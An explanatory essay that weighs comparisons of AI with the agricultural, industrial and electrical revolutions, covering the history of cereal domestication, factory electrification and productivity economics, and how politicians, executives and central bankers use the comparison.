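# Comparing AI to agriculture, industrialisation and electrification

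## What the comparison claims and the four changes it refers to

Politicians, company heads and researchers often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with the largest economic changes of the past: the beginning of farming, the industrial revolution, and the spread of electricity and then of computers. On 20 November 2026, for example, Donald Trump told a White House press conference that he agrees with people who say AI is bigger than the industrial revolution, according to *Трамп назвал развитие ИИ в США масштабнее промышленной революции* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The report also includes an earlier, more modest remark by Trump that AI could bring the fastest economic leap since the industrial revolution.

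### Size, path and policy

Comparing AI to agriculture, industrialisation or electrification can involve three separate claims. The claim of size is that AI's effects will be at least as large as those of the earlier transition. The claim of path is that the effects will arrive in the same order and at a similar pace. The claim of policy, which people use to argue for particular laws, is that what governments did or failed to do in the earlier transition shows what to do about AI.

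Someone can correctly predict the size of a change and still be wrong about how it will unfold and what policies it will need. Suppose an observer in Britain in 1750 had predicted that the new machines would change human life as much as farming had. That would have been a good prediction, but an observer who also expected the change to take thousands of years, as farming did, would have been shocked by the mills and railways of the next century. Parliament also could have learned little about policy from the arrival of farming, because the people who first grew cereals lived in small villages without states.

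The comparison could likewise be right about the size of AI's effect but wrong about its path. AI might raise output per person by as much as industrialisation did, but in fifteen years, and starting with programmers and lawyers rather than spinners and weavers. A law modelled on those that limited children's hours in cotton mills would then not help the people affected.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, said in a conversation at Stanford that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster" (McDowell, 2026). On a podcast, he described the pace as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century" (quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). Ten times the effect in a tenth of the time is a hundred times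 the average rate of change. Hassabis therefore accepts the claim of size but rejects the claim of path, at least on speed.

His policy proposal does not depend on the comparison with the industrial revolution either. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body to test the most advanced AI models. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, companies would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, and the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Hassabis says testing needs a new approach because AI is progressing rapidly, and one of his models for the body is a public-private partnership under federal oversight.

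### The four changes

Farming began independently in several parts of the world. In southwest Asia, people started to tend wild barley and wheat after the last ice age. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, place the domestication of the region's main cereals between about 9700 and 6000 BCE. People there domesticated goats, sheep, cattle and pigs in the same period. In China's lower Yangtze valley, a separate centre of domestication, rice that kept its grain on the stalk was dominant in cultivated fields by 7,000 years ago, according to *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice*. Farming eventually turned scattered groups of hunter-gatherers into large settled societies, though the health of early farmers suffered somewhat.

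Industrialisation began in Britain. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) dates it from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, and describes a shift to mechanised manufacturing and factories that brought unprecedented population growth and a rising quality of life. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power, though in use since the late eighteenth century, brought economic gains only after 1830. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

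Electricity became a business in the 1880s. Thomas Edison opened a power station in lower Manhattan in 1882, and by about 1930 most American homes had a connection, though few farms did. Factories also took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. Computing followed a similar timetable. Engineers in Britain and the United States built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, and about half of American homes had a computer by 2000.

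| Change | Where and when it began | Roughly how long it took | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Southwest Asia, from about 9700 BCE; separately in China and elsewhere | 2,000 to 4,000 years for domesticated wheat and barley to replace wild types | Hunter-gatherers became settled farmers |
| Industrialisation | Britain, from about 1750 | A century; gains from steam only after 1830 | Factories and machines replaced hand production, and growth became lasting |
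| Electrification | United States and western Europe, from the 1880s | 50 years to reach most American homes | Lighting, factory power, communication |
| Computing | Britain and the United States, from the 1940s | 50 to 60 years to reach half of American homes | Office work, communication, the handling of information |

These durations depend heavily on the starting date, though no reasonable choice makes any of the four changes sudden. Kishtainy dates the computing revolution from the late twentieth century, and the list of technological waves in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper dates it from 1980, when computers and telecommunications began to merge. Counted from 1980, the spread to half of American homes took only twenty years. Kishtainy notes that the productivity gains from information technology were larger than those from early steam and came faster.

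### How slowly wild cereals became crops

Farming is the extreme case and the one where the evidence has changed most. The main physical sign of a domesticated cereal is that its ear stays in one piece until somebody threshes it, so the plant depends on people to reproduce. A wild ear shatters when ripe and drops its grain, which is how the plant sows itself. The difference survives for thousands of years in charred remains, because shattering leaves a smooth scar where the pieces came apart and threshing leaves a rough one.

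Whitlam and colleagues looked for these scars at Sharara and el-Hemmeh, two sites 25 kilometres apart in southern Jordan. In layers from before 8700 BCE, barley and emmer wheat at both sites were still wild, although people lived in stone-built settlements and gathered or tended these plants. In the layer at el-Hemmeh from 7500 to 7000 BCE, most remains of both cereals were of the domesticated type. Across southwest Asia, ears that did not shatter became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BCE.

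Grain size followed a different timetable. Barley grains at el-Hemmeh were hardly larger when the plants were domesticated, averaging 2.47 by 1.77 millimetres, than when they were wild, averaging 2.40 by 1.64 millimetres. Archaeologists used to treat large grains as a sign of cultivation, on the theory that tilling buries seeds deeper and so favours big ones. Carbon isotopes in the grains, which reflect how much water a plant had while it grew, suggest that water was another cause. Larger grains at el-Hemmeh tended to come from better-watered plants, though water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation and cannot explain why grains at the wetter site, Sharara, were smaller. Whitlam and colleagues conclude that people managed cereals for a long time without tilling the way later farmers did. The plants first changed in form in response to their surroundings, and the genetic changes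 came afterwards.

According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, researchers took the first finds from the Fertile Crescent as evidence that domestication was rapid, with early farmers strongly favouring the plants that suited them. Richer finds then suggested that people cultivated wild plants for thousands of years before domesticated traits spread, and that the spread could take thousands more. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* puts the change in wheat and barley at 3,000 to 4,000 years, and the study of Yangtze rice gives at least 2,000 to 3,000. According to *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence*, human selection pressure on these plants was about as weak as ordinary natural selection.

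Not everyone accepts the slow chronology. *When half is more than the whole* warns against a simple reading of the shares of shattering and non-shattering remains, on which much of the case for slow domestication rests. The warning has some force, because about a tenth of the scars in modern wild barley are also rough, so a modest share of rough scars is weak evidence of domestication. The contrast between the two layers at el-Hemmeh is far too large to explain this way, but more than a thousand years separate them, so the site alone cannot show whether the change was gradual or abrupt. That question depends on the sequence across the whole region, where most of the evidence supports the slow view.

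None of the four earlier changes transformed the world within ten years, so anyone who expects AI to do so is predicting a faster change than any of them. Nobody alive in 8500 BCE could have noticed that an agricultural revolution was happening, and a British weaver born in 1750 could have died of old age before steam did much for the national economy. This slowness is a problem for the comparison, because people use the agricultural and industrial revolutions to convey that something sudden is under way, and the word "revolution" adds to that impression.

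There are a few ways to defend the comparison. One is to keep the claim about the size of the change, as Hassabis does, but drop the claim about the path it takes. Another is to start AI's clock earlier. If farming began when people first tended a stand of wild barley, AI arguably began with Alan Turing's work in 1950. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe two long lulls in the field since then. By that count, AI is more than seventy years old, and what looks like a sudden arrival is the late, steep part of a slow process. This seems fair, but it leaves open how long the steep part will last.

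Domestication was slow because cereals produce one generation a year, and the genes for a firm ear had to spread through whole populations of plants under weak selection. Software has no such limit, so the pace of domestication is poor evidence that AI must be slow or that it will be fast. Electricity and computing are better guides to pace because their main constraints were people and organisations.

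### General-purpose technologies, diffusion and productivity

Economists who study that kind of delay use the term "general-purpose technology", which also comes up throughout the debate about AI. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described such a technology in 1995 as one that is used in most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity has all three features. Homes, shops and factories came to use it, generators and motors got better and cheaper for decades, and it gave inventors a reason to work on refrigerators and washing machines.

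Economic arguments rely heavily on the last feature, because it means that most of the benefit comes from what other people build on top of the technology. The same feature explains why a very important invention can fail to qualify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and relations between states, but these weapons have no use in ordinary trades such as baking or accounting. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a somewhat looser definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues, which requires much initial scope for improvement, many uses and many "spillover effects". Kishtainy adds that such technologies often bring a new method of invention, and thinks AI probably does.

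Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users through the rest of the economy and society. Imagine a town with 100 bakeries of equal size, and a new electric mixer that lets a bakery produce 20% more bread. After ten years, 10 bakeries have the mixer, and the town's output of bread is up by 2%. After thirty years, 90 have it, and output is 18% above its original level, though the mixer has not improved. This is Crafts's point about steam, that an excellent invention can make almost no difference to national figures while few firms use it.

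Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and economists use it as a measure of technical progress. Suppose a bakery with 10 workers and 10 ovens makes 1,000 loaves a day. If it grows to 11 workers and 11 ovens, one would expect it to make 1,100 loaves. If it makes 1,155, which is 5% more than expected, its total factor productivity has risen by 5%. Because the measure includes everything left unexplained, the rise might come from a better recipe, a better kitchen layout or an error in counting the loaves.

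For a whole country, economists weight labour and capital by the share of national income that each earns:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1.5%, and capital earns a third of income, total factor productivity grows by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1%. A country that spends heavily on AI data centres adds to its capital, and its output may rise for that reason alone. Its total factor productivity rises only if it also gets more output from the same quantity of workers and machines.

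### Why farming and industry rank above electricity and computing

By these definitions, steam, electricity and the computer are all general-purpose technologies, but many writers rank the agricultural and industrial revolutions above any of them. The term "transformative AI" reflects this ranking. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic grant-maker, introduced it in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, so AI that was only as important as electricity would not qualify.

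Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defend the ranking on two grounds. The first is that farming changed the nature of civilisation, which neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine did on its own. The second is that industrialisation started self-sustaining growth in output that has continued to the present, whereas earlier periods of prosperity had faded. They support this with a chart of world output and war-making capacity from 2000 BCE onwards, in which both lines turn sharply upwards only at the industrial revolution. Electricity and computing arrived when the lines were already steep. Both belong to the industrial era, and one can see them as part of what kept its growth going.

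The chart supports only half of the ranking. It begins thousands of years after people in southwest Asia domesticated wheat, so it cannot show what farming did, and farming's place at the top rests on the more general argument about settled civilisation. Ranking the industrial revolution above electricity is also a problem, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "industrial revolution" both for the introduction of steam and coal in Britain and for the whole shift to lasting growth that followed. The broader sense is bound to outrank electricity because it includes much of what electricity achieved. A narrower comparison, between steam engines and electric motors, would be much closer, since steam might well have run out of things to improve without electricity.

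The ranking still helps show how much a speaker is claiming. Calling AI a general-purpose technology puts it beside electricity, and a person can accept that while doubting that AI will change society as much as farming or industrialisation did. Speakers do not always keep to one level. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis called AI "maybe the general purpose technology". That puts AI at the head of the class that includes steam and computers, but it is a far smaller claim than saying AI will be ten times the industrial revolution.

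## Who compares AI to past revolutions, and how audiences respond

People were comparing thinking machines to the industrial revolution before the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in 1955. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Cybernetics* (1948), a book on control and communication in animals and machines, that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm by making it compete with machinery. A new one, he wrote, would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first, but that people of ordinary ability would have nothing left that anyone would pay for.

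In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. A year earlier, he had written to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, to warn that automatic factories were coming. This early version of the comparison was a warning to workers from someone who wasn't selling the machines. No such unemployment followed in the 1950s or 1960s, though Wiener may have been too early.

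### Counting the revolutions

In *The Third Wave* (1980), Alvin Toffler, an American writer on the future, described farming as the first wave of change and industry as the second. The third, which he dated from the mid-1950s, was bringing computers, electronics and genetics. Toffler thought that farming had taken thousands of years to run its course and industry three hundred, and that the third wave would need only a few decades. Hassabis takes much the same position today, comparing AI to the earlier revolutions in size without claiming that it will follow the same path. Toffler wanted new political institutions because he saw national parliaments and mass parties as products of the factory age.

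In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, placed AI in a fourth revolution with robotics and genetic engineering. The first three were steam and railways, then electricity and mass production, then computing. Schwab expected the fourth to be fast, noting that the mechanical spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe while the internet spread around the world in less than ten. But he also noted that over a billion people still had no electricity, so the second revolution was unfinished more than a century after it began. Schwab, whose Forum exists to arrange cooperation between governments, companies and civil society, asked them to manage the change together.

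Writers number the revolutions differently. Computers belong to Wiener's second industrial revolution, Toffler's third wave and Schwab's third industrial revolution. When RIA Novosti reported Trump's remark of 20 November 2026, it added a note on two industrial revolutions, the later of which brought electric power, oil and chemicals. In the agency's quotation, Trump did not say which one he meant, and the size of his claim depends on it.

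### Electricity, fire and the AI companies

Electricity is a more modest comparison because it ranks AI with other general-purpose technologies, not above them. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, did most to popularise it with his 2017 slogan "AI is the new electricity". He argued that AI would change nearly every industry within several years, as electricity had a century before, though electricity took much longer. Ng wanted companies to adopt AI, and he soon left Baidu to teach it and to help manufacturers use it.

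Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called AI "more profound than electricity or fire" at a televised event in January 2018. The phrase was still being quoted in 2026, when *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented it as a reminder that AI is a critical resource. It is almost useless as a forecast, because nobody can date the spread of fire or measure what it did to output. Pichai also used fire to concede that AI carries danger, since fire kills and people had to learn to live with it. He was asking the public to accept AI, but with some care.

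Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made the comparison for longer and for more varied purposes. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he listed AI as a fourth great technological revolution, after farming, industry and computing. He expected it to make labour cheap and the owners of companies and land very rich. He therefore proposed annual taxes of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and 2.5% on the value of private land. The proceeds would go to every adult citizen.

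In his 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, Altman again described technology taking people from the Stone Age to farming and then to industry, and wrote that the next step depends on computing power and energy. He predicted that old occupations will vanish and better ones will replace them, since nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. He called for enough chips and power to keep AI from becoming a tool mainly for the rich, and did not propose a tax. Both essays argue that the gains should reach most people, but the first relies on redistribution and the second on building computing and energy infrastructure.

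On 9 February 2025, OpenAI compared ChatGPT to earlier inventions in a one-minute advertisement during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. About 127 million Americans watched the game. In the advertisement, moving black dots formed fire, the wheel and later inventions up to space flight, and then people using ChatGPT for everyday tasks. The slogan was "All progress has a starting point". The order of the pictures suggested that ChatGPT belonged among these inventions, but the advertisement gave no argument for this.

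Altman compared AI to electricity again on 2 September 2026, at a meeting of ministers from the G20 economies in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. According to *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, he told them that refusing AI would be "approximately as bad of an idea" as refusing electricity a century ago. He said governments could choose their own regulations and build or rent data centres, but using AI was "not negotiable". He also asked for heavy investment in computing, for the same reason as in 2024. He named attacks on computer systems, biological threats, and too much power in the hands of a small group as serious risks.

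Unlike most of the earlier remarks, Altman's draws a policy from the past, that countries should adopt the technology because those that adopted electricity did well. That is a good argument against a ban, but it has little bearing on milder restrictions. Electricity is also an odd choice for anybody who wants light rules, since no country had to give up safety rules to get a grid. In a newspaper column replying to Altman, *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, Ridyard (2026) points out that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols.

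Altman told the ministers that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could now do in 17 minutes what once took a start-up three months. He also predicted that within a decade people would hardly talk about AI, because they would expect it in every product. People came to take electricity for granted in the same way, but that took far longer, and Altman did not claim that AI would spread at electricity's pace.

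Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, spoke at the same meeting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* reports that Huang told countries to treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, and to build the data centres their economies need. Nvidia sells chips for these data centres. The comparison with roads also suggests that governments should pay for AI infrastructure, since they pay for most roads.

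### Governments and central banks

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, used the comparison on 26 October 2023 to introduce the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park the following week. He expected AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution, electricity or the internet had. He said each of those had brought dangers along with growth, and announced a state institute to test advanced models. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate.

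The Trump administration makes a similarly large claim about AI but draws a different policy from it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, all at once. It mainly proposed removing regulations that slow AI down and speeding up permits for data centres and power supply.

Trump explicitly linked AI's size to light regulation on 29 September 2026, at the launch of a government chatbot. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, an Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), quotes his promise never to stifle a technology that "will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He had lunch that day with the heads of the largest AI companies, who were divided. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for leading firms to slow down, while Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had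 played down the danger of AI escaping control. Afterwards Trump announced a voluntary accord with the companies that includes internal and external reviews, and praised their "self-policing".

Trump repeated the comparison at his press conference on 20 November. *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that he also defended data centres there and threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build them abroad. In the autumn of 2026, then, he fairly clearly wanted few limits on AI and wanted the investment made in the United States.

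Sunak and Trump agree about how much AI will matter, so that cannot explain their disagreement. If AI will matter as much as industrialisation, delaying it by a year would mean losing large benefits, and getting it badly wrong would do great harm. Which loss is larger depends on how likely serious harm is and whether rules would prevent it. The industrial revolution is little help in judging either, because the dangers that worried Sunak, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, had no counterpart in early factories.

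Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the US Federal Reserve in May 2026, is more careful. Speaking in Bangkok on 16 October, he called AI probably "the most consequential change" to the American and world economies "in my lifetime", according to China Daily's *Fed chief warns of 'bumpy' AI ride as job impact unclear* (2026). Warsh was born in 1970, after American homes were electrified, so he ranked AI above the personal computer and the internet without comparing it to electricity or steam. He does use the word "revolution", and in July he placed the economy in its "first or second inning", a baseball phrase meaning that most of the game is still to come, as The Pulse of NH's *'Revolution'* (2026) reported.

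Warsh has said more than most politicians about what the economy may go through before AI's gains arrive. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) quotes his warning that AI is raising demand before it raises supply. Companies are buying chips and building data centres now, but the extra goods and services will come later, if at all, so prices may rise in the meantime. He expects the route to the gains to be "very bumpy" and says nobody knows which firms will make the money.

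These claims also matter to central bankers. If AI lets the economy produce much more, the economy can grow faster without inflation, and Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh had earlier used that argument in favour of lower interest rates. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026) describes his August speech, in which he said the country was at a "hinge point", as a challenge to old assumptions about how fast America can grow. By 16 November he was talking more about the risks. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he still thought AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average, but that he also described a fall in share prices leading to a slowdown and higher unemployment. Three days earlier, his deputy, Philip Jefferson, had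 said that lasting productivity growth could push interest rates up, because firms would want to borrow and invest more. Even people who accept that AI's effects will be this large can therefore disagree about what a central bank should do.

The San Francisco Fed (2026) uses electricity to make a claim about the path AI might follow. Its letter describes how the gains from electricity came only after firms had redesigned production and retrained their workers.

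At the Bangkok meetings, International Monetary Fund head Kristalina Georgieva said that governments largely failed to keep their promises of retraining in earlier industrial revolutions, and that this contributed to social division and populism, China Daily reports. She wants governments to "protect people, not jobs", for instance by subsidising companies that hire displaced workers. Earlier revolutions created more jobs in the long run, she said, but she doubts that AI will fully repeat this pattern because it may be able to do some of the jobs it creates.

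Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reports other comparisons made by speakers in Bangkok. Georgieva likened AI to a Formula 1 car that needs barriers to protect the crowd. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the race was at night and the cars might have no brakes. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI to the opening of world trade, which brought overall gains while many millions of people lost their livelihoods. The racing comparison leads directly to a demand for barriers and the trade comparison to the question of who loses, whereas speakers can draw almost any lesson from the industrial revolution because it was so large and its effects were so mixed.

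| Date | Speaker | Earlier change | Claims | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–50 | Wiener | Industrial revolution | Size | Protection for workers |
| 1980 | Toffler | Farming, industry | Size; faster path | New political institutions |
| 2016 | Schwab | Steam, electricity, computing | Size; faster path | Joint management by governments and business |
| 2017 | Ng | Electricity | Size; faster path | Adoption by companies |
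| 2018 | Pichai | Fire, electricity | Size | Public acceptance |
| 2021 | Altman | Farming, industry, computing | Size | A tax on companies and land, shared among citizens |
| October 2023 | Sunak | Industry, electricity, internet | Size | Safety work, no rush to regulate |
| 2024 | Altman | Farming, industry | Size; similar path for jobs | Investment in chips and energy |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's advertisement | Fire, the wheel, later inventions | Size | Public acceptance, users |
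| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Industrial revolution, renaissance | Size | Light regulation, data centres |
| 2026 | San Francisco Fed | Electricity | Similar path | Understanding of slow gains |
| September 2026 | Altman | Electricity | Size; policy | Adoption, investment in computing |
| October 2026 | Warsh | None by name | Size, within his lifetime; uncertain path | Stable prices during the change |
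| October 2026 | Georgieva | Earlier industrial revolutions | Policy; partly similar path | New protections |
| September and November 2026 | Trump | Industrial revolution | Size | Light regulation, investment at home |

The most common claim by far is about how big a change AI will be. Several speakers who make it expect AI to move faster than earlier revolutions did, which weakens any lesson they might draw from those revolutions about timing. Only Altman in 2026 and Georgieva argue from what governments did, and both do so in short remarks without historical detail.

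### Whether the comparison is marketing

OpenAI's advertisement was marketing, and critics suspect that many of the other comparisons are too. Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026), an article from an environmental website, argues that AI offers far fewer benefits than the industry advertises, and that companies rely on what it will supposedly do rather than on what it can do now. Comparing AI to the industrial revolution lets a seller promise an enormous effect without naming a date, and makes doubters look like people who once opposed the light bulb. Altman, Huang and Pichai all run companies that gain if ministers and customers believe the comparison.

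The usual reply to the claim that the comparison benefits only AI companies is that people with opposed interests also make it. Wiener made it when warning a trade union. Georgieva, who wants help for displaced workers, makes it too, and Pope Leo XIV has compared AI to the industrial revolution in defence of human dignity and labour. White House economists use the comparison to argue that countries which adopt AI early will pull ahead.

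The reply defeats the simplest version of the charge, that the industry invented the comparison to sell its products, but it is weaker evidence that the comparison is true. A union adviser, a pope and a chip-maker disagree about what should happen, but audiences are more likely to listen to each of them if they believe that something historic is under way. The three might also agree because the phrase is vague. A speaker's motives are poor evidence for or against the comparison, and Altman's interest in selling AI has no bearing on how quickly factories or hospitals will find uses for it. Records of use and output are better evidence, but they change quickly, so a complaint about what AI can do "now" needs a date.

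### What surveys and experiments have found

Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, told a Silicon Valley audience in February 2026 that mixed reactions to AI are no surprise. She notes in the prepared text of the speech, *The AI Moment?* (Daly 2026), that people also had mixed feelings about electricity and the car. This is true but only partly reassuring, because both technologies were widely adopted. People also had mixed feelings about nuclear power, and several countries decided not to use it.

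The American public is far less hopeful about AI than the people who work on it. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and 5,400 US adults. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the adults. Pew's question did not mention a past revolution. Someone who thinks of child labour and slums could easily agree that AI will be as big as the industrial revolution and like it less for that reason.

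In *From Tools to Thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI. Over twelve months they collected more than 12,000 and sorted them into twenty main types. They used language models to score each metaphor for warmth, competence and human-likeness. Over the year, the average score for human-likeness rose by 34% and the average for warmth by 41%. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI and willingness to use it.

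That is a substantial link for a single phrase, but it does not show that metaphors cause trust. People who already like AI may call it a friend because they like it. The metaphors in the title, tools and thieves, also describe something a person deals with directly, whereas politicians' comparisons, such as "the new industrial revolution", describe an event that happens to a whole society.

Experiments can test the effect of a description by giving different people different descriptions of the same system. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had 260 participants work with what they believed was a chatbot. Some descriptions likened the chatbot to something of low ability, such as a toddler, and others to a trained professional. Hidden human operators wrote the replies without knowing which description each participant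 had read. After using the chatbot, participants who had expected little rated it higher than those who had expected a lot. In a separate test, people were keener to try a system that sounded capable.

If people responded to claims about whole economies as they do to claims about chatbots, grand comparisons would win attention first and cause disappointment later. But that is a large extrapolation, because users can check a chatbot's performance within minutes and nobody can check a claim about the next industrial revolution that soon.

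People's beliefs about an AI system's motives also affect how they judge it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people hold the same kind of conversation with an AI system for mental health support. They told some that it had caring motives, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. People who expected a caring system found it more trustworthy and effective.

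None of these experiments isolates the effect of comparing AI to past revolutions. To do that, researchers could give three groups the same paragraph about AI, adding a sentence comparing it to electricity for one group, a sentence comparing it to the industrial revolution for another, and nothing for the third. They would then ask each group how soon they expect large effects, how worried they are and what rules they support. They would also need to ask what people believe about the industrial revolution, since the comparison might reassure people who associate it with rising living standards but alarm those who associate it with conditions in the mills.

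The technology's name also affects how people see it. *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, that changed only the term for a system that makes decisions about people. The term affected how complex the system seemed and how far participants trusted it. On 29 September 2026, the day he promised not to stifle AI, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to federal agencies. Rugaber notes that the Federal Reserve now uses the new term, so Warsh spoke in November about the effects of "SI".

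## The view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did

The San Francisco Fed's point that electricity brought gains only after firms had redesigned production goes back to the Stanford economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David asked why American businesses had bought so many computers and gained so little from them, and used the history of the factory motor to explain it. By 1900, businesses had been able to buy electric power for almost two decades, but it had added very little to national output.

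People who apply this history to AI expect AI's effects to take decades, however large they turn out to be.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

A typical American factory of the early 1880s had a single source of power, often a steam engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked the shafts to the machines, and other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

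The first factories to run on electricity, from 1883, simply replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The switch made sense because the mill could draw cheap power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

During the 1890s, some firms divided the shafting into short lengths, each with its own motor and group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors for perhaps 40 departments. A department could now start, stop or break down without affecting the others. Firms that made this change typically used 20 to 25% less coal, but the saving did little for profits, because energy for driving machines was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product.

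The last step was to put a motor on each machine, which got rid of the shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines. It looked wasteful, since the separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group. But without the shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order they were used, run cranes overhead, and let in daylight where the belts had been. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. Devine quotes the engineer F. B. Crocker, who reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

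Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The productivity gain came late in this process, about forty years after Edison opened his power station in Manhattan. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. According to figures in Devine, factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work.

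Owners had good reasons to wait. A steam-powered mill could run for decades, and it rarely paid to tear down a working building for a better layout. Machine tool makers also had to redesign their products to take a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range. The delay also has an arithmetical cause. In the town of 100 bakeries described earlier, only a few would buy the new mixer at the start, and bread output would grow fastest when the most bakeries were buying it. David showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it is more than halfway through its spread. Electric power in American factories passed that point around 1920.

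Electricity was probably not the only reason productivity grew faster in the 1920s. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe ended in the same period, and that the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. Expensive labour gave firms a strong reason to reorganise. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which could be explained by either electricity or higher wages, since both affected all the branches. Better evidence for electricity's effect is that the industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their buildings and machines.

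### Steam before electricity, and computers after it

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In a 2004 article, Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth from 1760 to 1800, and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. At the second rate, a worker who produced £100 of goods in 1800 would have produced about 60 pence more in 1830 because of steam. Steam's contribution then rose to about 0.2 points a year from 1830 to 1850 and 0.4 from 1850 to 1870, mostly because of railways.

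In 1800, waterwheels still supplied British industry with about three times as much power as steam did. Kishtainy writes in an article for the IMF (2025) that each technology required a different reorganisation. Firms had to move workers into factories for steam, rebuild production lines for electricity, and change how they ran their offices for computers.

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Review of Books*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, shows that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

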